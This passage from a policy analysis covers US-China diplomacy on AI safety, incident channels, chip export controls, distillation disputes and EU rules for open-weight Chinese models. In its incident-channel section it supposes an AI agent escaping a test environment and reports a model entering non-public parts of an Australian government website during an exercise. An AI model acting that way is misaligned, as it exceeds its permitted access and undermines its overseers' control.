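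The two governments could have reached the same result without the dialogue. The United States had already adopted the principle in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and the governments held their own AI talks in 2024. Showing that the dialogue made the difference would require either a draft that passed from it to the negotiators or an official's statement crediting it. Without either, it is fair to conclude only that the dialogue may have helped.

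### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that participants such as Xue Lan and Bengio have no authority to commit the Chinese government or an American company. Supporters answer that this lack of authority allows them to speak frankly. Singer and colleagues argue that safety ideas may spread more durably when Chinese institutions adopt them for their own reasons than when a treaty imposes them. Singer is not a neutral observer because he convenes Track II dialogues himself, according to the Carnegie Endowment's page for Singer and Munga (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Shanghai AI Laboratory's adoption of red lines supports the argument. The argument is weaker for DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose staff have not visibly joined the discussion and which lose time and customers if they delay a release.

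Participants may also be too optimistic about what governments will accept. Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience negotiating with China and six people involved in Track II or AI safety work to rate 12 possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. The former officials thought only two topics had a better than even chance of leading to productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II and AI safety group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

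The survey had 13 respondents, all from Kimmel's own contacts and referrals, so it cannot measure opinion in either community. It is still a useful warning, because the former officials had seen earlier talks with China fail. The topics with the highest combined scores for value and feasibility included AI help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, biosecurity controls on models, and misuse by non-state groups. These are close to the priorities of the London statement, so the scientists had at least chosen subjects that experienced negotiators might take up.

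Critics in Washington suspect that Beijing uses talks to collect information or improve its image. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA largely because it wanted a place in global discussions. They also report American worries that technical cooperation could accidentally improve China's dangerous capabilities. Kimmel adds that either government may want to talk without taking action, since a dialogue makes it look responsible and can delay binding rules.

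Information can flow in both directions. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former US officials who argue that talks on AI safety give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and weaknesses. The risk of revealing sensitive information also depends on the subject, since a shutdown test reveals much less than a set of questions about pathogens. A government that joins mainly for its image still gives its safety advocates something to cite at home, although it may never act on what they say.

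Visa problems and suspicion can keep useful people away from these dialogues. The United States has put BAAI, a CnAISDA member, on its Entity List, and members of Congress have proposed restricting AI research with China. An American researcher might reasonably avoid a meeting that could lead to questions from an employer or the government, though it is hard to know how many have. All five IDAIS meetings took place in Europe or China, which may reflect difficulties with travel to the United States or simply where the hosts were based. Meeting in Singapore removes some of the practical obstacles, but not an employer's fear of political trouble.

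The last objection, that the statements go unimplemented, is mostly correct. The Beijing signatories proposed that countries make access to their markets depend on an international audit of the other country's AI rules, but no country does this. China's draft export controls do use thresholds for computation and capability, but mainly to track and protect valuable technology. The supporters' best reply is that such proposals give governments prepared options when an incident makes them willing to act. This is somewhat persuasive for the London plan, which already explains the purpose of a delay before an open-weight release and who should get early access. But the legal compact it calls for would need governments to agree, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit without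 a formal AI agreement.

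## Agreements between governments

The legal compact that the London scientists asked for would require governments to agree on a rule and write it into their own law. By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI, warn each other about serious incidents and keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions. Neither has promised to restrict the publication of model weights. China has founded an international organisation for AI cooperation, but the United States has not joined it.

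### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 was the first international text on frontier AI that both the United States and China signed. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, through misuse or by accident. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that frontier developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. But they set no thresholds and left each country to make its own rules. China did not sign the ministers' statement at the Seoul summit six months later. It did sign the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and the UK declined to.

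Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would start talks on AI. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency line for AI.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and the head of the Foreign Ministry's North American department led the Chinese side. Four people who attended said the Americans arrived with high hopes but were quickly disappointed when the Chinese delegation dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic. According to the two governments' separate accounts, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their AI industry. The delegations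 had come to discuss different problems, and with a US election less than six months away, neither had much reason to make concessions. They didn't meet again in this format.

The contacts did produce one result. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks for months and had avoided a public declaration on the subject until then. The two governments had to give up little, because neither wanted to let a machine make that decision. The agreement also doesn't involve any companies, since it concerns how the two governments run their own armed forces.

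### The three summits of 2026

After Lima, the governments did not formally discuss AI risks until Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry then announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue, although Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confirmed it in interviews.

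Bessent wanted the dialogue to aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, as Concordia AI reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. China did not say what the dialogue would cover. Non-state actors can get a powerful model most easily when its developer publishes the weights. If Bessent meant this literally, he was asking China to reconsider its open-weight policy, which its president would publicly endorse two months later.

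In September, Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments published separate lists of what they had agreed. The seventh item in the Chinese list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), is an agreement to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American list is in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (White House, 2026).

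The leaders met for the third time in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. He added that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it.

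A day later, Bessent described another agreement, on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" but then mentions only major military operations. The difference is large, because armies already use software for many smaller decisions. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

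The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. Its only statement on AI is Xi's call for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on "AI protocols" to keep powerful models from non-state actors (Bessent) | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI, with no stated scope |
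| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails", undefined (Trump), and human involvement in military decisions (Bessent) | A call from Xi for coordination on safety risks and human control |

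The disagreement over names is mostly harmless. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the same technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to the new term, but China's own list never uses it. An agreement with binding duties would need one definition, since officials could otherwise argue that it didn't cover an ordinary coding model because the model was not "super intelligence".

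The omissions in November matter more. If Beijing regarded minimum guardrails as a commitment, it would probably have mentioned them, since Xi has asked for safeguards more consistently than Trump has. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described Xi urging safeguards and Trump resisting curbs at the September summit. In Geneva two years earlier, however, the Americans had been the ones warning about runaway AI.

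### Whether the November dialogue took place

The first session of the new dialogue took place in New York on 20 September, just before Xi's visit. Bessent had suggested in May that talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. In that time Chinese developers published the weights of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 and GLM-5.3.

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the wider talks that included the AI session, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also took part, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The talks also covered trade and critical minerals. China Media Group's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵* (2026) confirms that the governments held this first AI dialogue under their existing trade consultation mechanism. This gives the dialogue access to Bessent and He, whom their presidents trust. But neither man's department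 tests models, and AI has to share meeting time with trade issues such as soybeans and tariffs.

The governments had promised another exchange for November, but there is no public sign that they held one separate from the Shenzhen summit. On 10 November, Bessent said the summit would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later the governments had still not announced a date. China had not publicly confirmed Bessent's agenda either.

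Officials may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview mentions a session between AI delegations, any delegation leaders or any comparison of tests. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year.

Pre-release testing is the right subject for talks on open-weight models, and the two sides can exchange testing methods without revealing a model or accepting a limit. If the dialogue takes place, an agreed list of cyber tests would be more useful than another statement about human control.

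### How the incident channel would work

Bessent describes the channel as a direct way for either government to quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models. Berkowitz mentions comparisons with the Cold War "red telephone". The governments have not published what counts as serious, who would answer, or what the recipient should do next.

For a channel to work, someone has to notice the incident, a government has to judge that it crosses an agreed threshold, an official has to pass a message to a named counterpart, and the counterpart has to respond. During the Cold War, each superpower could watch for the other's missiles itself. But when an AI agent escapes from a test environment, often only its developer knows at first, so the government depends on the company to report it. The Chinese company pledge requires signatories to have an emergency plan but not to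 warn anyone outside the company. Governments would therefore have to require developers to report such incidents domestically before agreeing to report them to each other.

The threshold is difficult to set because the damage often becomes clear only later. EconoTimes reports that during an internal exercise in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. Whether Washington should have warned Beijing depends on how the threshold is defined. The answer is no if the threshold is the harm done, but probably yes if it is a model acting outside its permitted environment, because a similar model could do the same to a Chinese system. The second definition is better for early warning, though it would produce more messages and companies would like it less.

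The channel's clearest benefit is to prevent a mistaken response. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made the same point in May. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, a call within the hour could persuade Beijing that no one had ordered it, but only if officials on both sides already had a relationship.

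Suppose that a criminal group in a third country downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro, removes its refusals and uses it to shut down an American hospital. Moonshot would have no record of what the copy did and couldn't switch it off. China would probably learn of the attack from the news, so it couldn't give the prompt warning that Bessent described. It might also deny that the incident involved "its" model, since the group had modified the weights and was running them abroad.

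| Incident | Who would probably notice first | What the developer can do | How the channel could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes during its developer's own tests | The developer | Stop the model and examine the logs | The developer's government warns the other |
| A customer misuses a model on the developer's servers | The victim or the developer | Close the account and correct the fault | The governments exchange evidence and confirm that the fault is fixed |
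| A stranger misuses a downloaded copy in a third country | The victim | Explain the model's known weaknesses | The victim's government asks for technical help and checks that no state was involved |

In the hospital case, the police in the third country could seize the servers, and a hosting company could cut off the customer. A line between Washington and Beijing would not reach either of them, so the United States would have to contact that country separately through existing police or cybersecurity channels.

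The channel would still be worth using. Moonshot could tell the Americans whether it had seen similar behaviour in testing, which might help them defend other hospitals. China could say that its government was not involved. Most importantly, the American evidence would reach a ministry that can delay the next release. The released model could not be recalled, but officials in Beijing could have a documented reason to examine its successor more closely. These exchanges would happen only if the two governments agreed to report misuse of each other's models as well as failures of their own, which Bessent has not described as part of the channel.

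### WAICO and the Global AI Governance Action Plan

A channel between Washington and Beijing leaves out the countries where many people will run Chinese models. China launched a separate organisation for them, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai in July 2026. Its 29 founding members are China and 28 partner nations, which Asia Times describes as mainly from the Global South (loosely, developing countries). The United States, whose companies lead frontier AI and which also has its own open-weight developers, is not a member.

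Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in July 2025, the same day China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan. China wanted the organisation to promote joint innovation, help developing countries gain access to AI, and bring national rules and technical standards closer together. China did not propose an inspectorate that could test models or punish developers. Like most international organisations, WAICO can influence a company only if a member government puts its agreements into national law.

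The 13-point Action Plan is the fullest statement of what China wants such cooperation to achieve. It strongly favours open source, calling for international open-source communities and for countries to share non-sensitive resources such as technical documents. It also calls for compliance rules and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. Its safety section proposes testing for risks, managing AI systems by grade and sharing information about threats.

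These proposals could support a release test for open models. The word "non-sensitive" implies that some things should stay private, and graded management could mean stricter treatment for the most capable models. But the plan doesn't define what is sensitive or name a capability that would justify withholding weights. It is also a political programme that imposes no legal duties on companies.

Restrictions on releases are also unlikely to start in WAICO, because its members joined partly to gain access to AI, and free Chinese models are the most obvious thing it can offer them. A government that uses Qwen because it can't afford an American service would have good reason to oppose a rule against releasing the next version's weights.

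The organisation could be more useful after a release. Its members could name contacts for incidents involving downloaded models, share advice on safe hosting, and agree to act against a host that knowingly serves criminals. These measures would help with the hospital case and fit the plan's call to share information about threats. They would not require China to give up open weights.

WAICO is also one of several competing forums. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that within about six weeks, the G7 invited the heads of frontier AI companies to its summit in France, the UN opened a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all 193 member states in Geneva, and China prepared for the Shanghai conference. In November, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. Asked about the agreement, China's Foreign Ministry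 spokesperson Mao Ning criticised closed and exclusive circles, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). American officials could make much the same criticism of WAICO. Of these forums, only the UN dialogue includes both the United States and China, but 193 governments are unlikely to agree on a cyber test quickly.

### How to negotiate with Beijing

Many Chinese experts, and some American ones, favour narrow technical talks. Xiao Qian calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and wants both countries to focus on risks they clearly share. She suggests exchanges on how to evaluate models, joint or parallel exercises, and shared terminology. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings would also begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Supporters argue that criminals with a powerful model threaten both countries, so cooperation is in each country's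 own interest.

Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's, proposes building on the Lima statement by including other nuclear powers and adding detailed procedures for assessing risk. The proposal would not address open weights, but it looks a little more realistic than it did in May, because Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced agreements on nuclear risks in Shenzhen, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

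The two sides may disagree about what narrow talks should cover. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on cyberattacks, loss of control and incident reporting, but she warns against using AI security as a reason to treat open-source models in general as a security matter. She also warns that China would reject risk frameworks defined by the United States alone. Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors conflicts with her position on open-source models. Talks could therefore make good progress on testing and shutdowns without ever addressing the publication of weights. A jointly written cyber threshold that applied only to the few most capable models would be most likely to satisfy both Cai and Bessent.

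In a more ambitious bargain, the United States would let Chinese companies buy better AI chips, and China would require tests or delays before its developers published frontier weights. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so the chips would compensate them for the time and customers they lose by waiting. Moonshot might find it easier to keep a model on its own servers if it had enough of them. The United States could also stop approving new sales if China broke its promise.

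Opponents reply that the chips would help China train stronger models, including military ones, and that the United States could not take back chips it had already sold. Safety promises are also harder to check than chip shipments. Offering chips in exchange for safety measures could even encourage Beijing to hold back measures it would otherwise take for its own protection.

Recent events suggest that Washington would have to offer a lot. Chips and AI guardrails were both on the agenda in May, as The Next Web reported, but the leaders did not announce a deal to trade one for the other. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy with a licence, as China tries to build its own supply. If so, access to the H200 is no longer much of an incentive. Washington would have to offer something better, which it is less willing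 to sell than it was in the spring.

The Trump administration combines talks with pressure. It tightened the chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit. After the summit, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also sees a need for both. He has argued that pacing frontier development would require cooperation with China, but has warned that China should not become the dominant AI power.

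The case for this approach is that a country with a secure lead has room to slow down for safety, that Beijing has more reason to negotiate while it is behind, and that Washington loses less from pressure than from a concession if the talks fail. Critics in China see the pressure as evidence of bad faith. Asia Times reports that commentators there expected Washington to tighten controls further whatever came of the September summit. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) argues that technology barriers raise the cost of innovation and leave less room for cooperation. Although it objects to the pressure, the same article wants the dialogue to cover malicious use, controllability and the handling of sudden incidents.

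The best approach depends mainly on whether Beijing already wants stricter controls on model releases for its own reasons. If it does, as the Chinese warnings about loss of control suggest, narrow talks should be enough and offering chips would be unnecessary. If it does not, narrow talks will produce shared vocabulary but delay few models. The near-automatic export licences for open weights suggest that this is currently the case. It makes sense to begin with the tests, because they are useful either way and would show how much more China is willing to do.

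### How an agreement would reach a developer

None of these agreements binds a company that publishes weights. The Bletchley Declaration and the summit outcomes are political commitments between governments, and a Chinese court or ministry could not enforce them against Moonshot.

| Agreement | What it asks of governments | Step needed to bind an open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Cooperate on frontier risks | A national law or rule on testing |
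| Lima statement | Keep humans in control of nuclear weapons | None possible, since it does not concern releases |
| AI dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | An agreed test, then a Chinese rule that requires it |
| Incident channel | Warn each other | A duty for companies to report incidents to their government |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Undefined | A definition, then a Chinese rule |
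| WAICO and the Action Plan | Cooperate on access, standards and safety | Adoption by each member in its own law |

If participants in the dialogue agreed on a cyber test and a score above which a developer should delay releasing a model, China could make them binding through the Ministry of Commerce's export licences or the Cyberspace Administration's filing rules. Either step would require a decision in Beijing but not a treaty.

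Deciding who should take that step may be the harder part. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some role in frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or talks with China. In China, it says, responsibility is similarly spread across regulators, ministries, the security services and the armed forces. For example, He Lifeng could agree to something in a trade meeting that the Cyberspace Administration had no instructions to carry out.

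Chinese experts such as Cai insist on reciprocity, so Beijing would expect Amazon to meet the same test before publishing a successor to its open-weight model Ergo. But the evaluation process that Trump ordered in June is voluntary and reportedly excludes open models, so American negotiators would be asking China to impose a legal duty that the United States cannot yet impose on its own developers.

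## Sanctions, chip controls and foreign market rules

Foreign governments can influence Chinese AI developers without waiting for Beijing to act. The United States can cut Chinese companies off from American chips and suppliers, and the EU can set conditions for offering AI in its market. American restrictions have slowed some Chinese developers but don't require them to make their models safer. The EU's AI Act does, but it is hard to enforce against a company that does little in Europe beyond uploading model files.

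### What chip controls limit

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and the best ones are American designs, mostly Nvidia's. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers got around this partly by renting chips in South-East Asian data centres. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that many American lawmakers considered this a loophole, because the controls covered shipping chips but not using them remotely.

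BIS closed much of the loophole with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals

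12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with about the same score, or 2.7 times the threshold. The rule therefore covers any serious attempt to train a frontier model in a rented data centre. BIS counts linked sites together, so a developer can't escape the rule by splitting the work among them. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

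BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. In the same rule, it abolished the Biden administration's January 2025 export classification for AI model weights, a control that was never enforced.

The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The rule could also delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, until 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If Z.ai is right, limited computing power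 also leads developers to build capable models with fewer parameters, and safety rules based on model size will miss more of them.

Slower releases improve safety somewhat, because defenders get more time to repair software before the next jump in models' hacking ability. But a company that tests every model for biological risks gets no more chips than one that tests nothing. Washington could change that by attaching conditions to export licences. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) already requires applicants for advanced chip licences to list remote users in China and several other countries, and requires an independent laboratory to check each shipment. The Commerce Department could also require buyers to test their models for dangerous capabilities before publishing them.

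### Whether scarcity encourages open release

Chip controls may reduce the number of strong Chinese models but have the unwelcome side effect of making each one more likely to be open. The controls add to the shortage of servers, which gives a developer a reason to publish its weights and let other firms serve the users, as with Kimi K3. The November rule could strengthen this incentive, because developers can use rented foreign chips to serve users as well as to train models.

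Chip controls may be part of the reason Chinese companies publish their models' weights, but they don't fully explain it. ByteDance faces the same controls and keeps its flagship models closed, while Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it wants and still published the weights of Ergo. Chinese companies also publish to win foreign users and to please the state. Selling them more chips would make it easier for them to keep a model private but would not give them a reason to do so.

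### The distillation dispute over Kimi K3

AI companies routinely distil their own models, training a smaller model on a larger one's answers to make a cheaper version. The dispute is over Chinese companies allegedly distilling American models in breach of the terms of use. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

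The US government took up the accusation after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, who wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". American officials were also investigating whether Moonshot had trained K3 on restricted Nvidia GB300 chips outside China, according to *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

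China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. Its spokesperson said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson added that China would take "all measures necessary" to defend its interests but also wanted more dialogue on AI. The Georgetown research centre CSET, which translated the statement, noted that the ministry denied the charge while defending distillation as common practice in both countries.

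The release dates of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 don't rule out that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers, though Moonshot's defenders cite them as evidence against it. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee who joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, because Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. But R Street's *Model Panic* records that the Commerce Department shut down access to Fable 5 on 12 June for 18 days, so people had been using the model before then. Moonshot could also have added Fable's answers late in K3's training without starting again.

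A better argument is that distillation cannot account for K3's quality. Dean Ball of OpenAI has said so publicly, which carries some weight because OpenAI would benefit if people believed the opposite. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks the effect of distillation is overstated and shrinking. Other experts cited by Shen say that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so "theft" is the wrong word even if Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms.

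In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a longer accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai, and state that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3. They describe proxy services called "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from, and software that switches to another route when an American company blocks one. They also think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

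The advisory asserts the link between Fable and K3 without publishing the records that would prove it, and at least one passage is careless. It says DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Both models it allegedly distilled came out later, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 that September. The mistake does not clear Moonshot, but it is a reason to want to see the underlying evidence.

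Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, made further allegations. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on the replies.

The strongest evidence for dependence on distillation comes from a person familiar with Z.ai's plans, who told The Business Times that better American safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for GLM-5.5's delay. Those safeguards would have had little effect on a company that did not rely on American models' outputs. Chinese developers therefore probably collected such outputs on a large scale, but nobody has shown publicly how much of K3's ability came from those outputs.

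Anthropic argues that illicit distillation is a safety risk because the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is probably true, since a company copying Claude's coding skill has little reason to copy its refusals. But the missing safeguards make only a modest difference for open-weight models, because users can remove refusals anyway. Stopping distillation would delay dangerous capabilities more than it would improve safeguards.

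The United States has imposed few of the sanctions it threatened. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that on 24 November the Commerce Department added a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba to the Entity List, along with the data centre company Megaspeed and its affiliates. It listed them over the risk of chip diversion, not over distillation. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule contains no claim that any diversion occurred. Moonshot does not appear to have been listed so far. American companies' technical defences have therefore done more to slow distillation than the US government's threats have.

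### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties do not apply if the developer publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence.

This exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", meaning its capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Openness can replace some of the paperwork because people can examine the model themselves, but it does not stop people from misusing a powerful model. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative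 there.

The Act presumes systemic risk once training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in China's draft export controls. By the usual estimate, DeepSeek-V3 (37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens) took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or about a third of the threshold. A model with 95 billion active parameters would cross the line after about 17.5 trillion tokens, only slightly more than V3 used. The largest Chinese models of 2026 are therefore probably above it, although outsiders need the developer's figures to be sure. The European Commission also counts computation from the last phase of training, on which Moonshot spent heavily for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

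A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users. The Commission's power to designate matters for efficient models like GLM-5.4 and for any developer that saves computation by distilling someone else's model.

A company that only uploads weights is still answerable for the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, offering a model for download from a public repository counts as placing it on the market, and the developer, not the repository, is its provider, even if the developer is in Beijing. Someone who modifies the model substantially can become the provider of the new version, but the modification must use more than about a third of the original training compute, and most people who remove a model's refusals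 use far less.

Under the guidelines, a licence that restricts commercial use does not count as free and open-source, so Kimi K3, whose licence limits selling access to the model, might not qualify for the exemption regardless of its size. A developer can also exclude the EU in its licence, as Tencent has done for several of its Hunyuan models. Companies in the EU can still download the weights, but one that builds such a model into a product becomes responsible for the model.

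### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are much weaker against a developer with no presence in Europe. The EU would struggle to collect a fine from a start-up with no European office or bank account. Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, has much more to lose than DeepSeek. A recall also cannot reach copies already downloaded. Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, but Italians could still download the weights.

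The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice that helps companies show they comply with the law. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework and to send the Commission a report on each model by the time of its release. These commitments are close to what coordination on open weights would need. The first signatories, listed in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral but no Chinese company. Chinese developers could still sign later, and any that don't must show in some other way that they comply.

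### American proposals to ban or label Chinese models

A 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley would ban imports of AI technology developed in China. The narrower No Adversarial AI Act, also proposed in 2025, would bar federal agencies from using AI from China and other adversaries. Uren cites an Axios report in which a source close to the administration said that leading AI laboratories or their allies push for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

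A general ban would hurt many American users and stop few criminals. In its statement, MOFCOM cited nearly 200 US start-ups that asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse July's break-in because the American models' guardrails blocked the work. A criminal who would use Kimi to attack a hospital is unlikely to obey an import ban, and R Street says that blocking one company's model doesn't block the capability. After Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos in April, two security firms achieved comparable results within weeks by running older open models together.

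A ban on government use is easier to defend, since an agency can choose its suppliers and has secrets to protect. But Semafor reports that Samm Sacks, a China technology expert, thinks safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. She is right about where the data goes, though a model on an American server can still have hidden faults, so the agency would also need to test it.

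Labels would leave the choice to buyers. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a Center for a New American Security report, makes a similar recommendation that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. When Remler wrote in June, the department had published only three, all weeks or months late. Three days is ambitious for more than a first set of tests, but even partial results would help a hospital or bank decide whether to wait. Labels would be harder to keep on modified copies, of which Qwen alone has more than 100,000.

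### What hosting platforms can remove

Most users get these models through hosts, and many of the important hosts are American. Hugging Face can delete a model's page, add a warning, or make people identify themselves before downloading the model. A cloud company that runs the model can also watch for misuse and cut off customers. Remler proposes that the Commerce Department write best practices for testing the security of such models on cloud services, which would improve safety for everyone who rents access.

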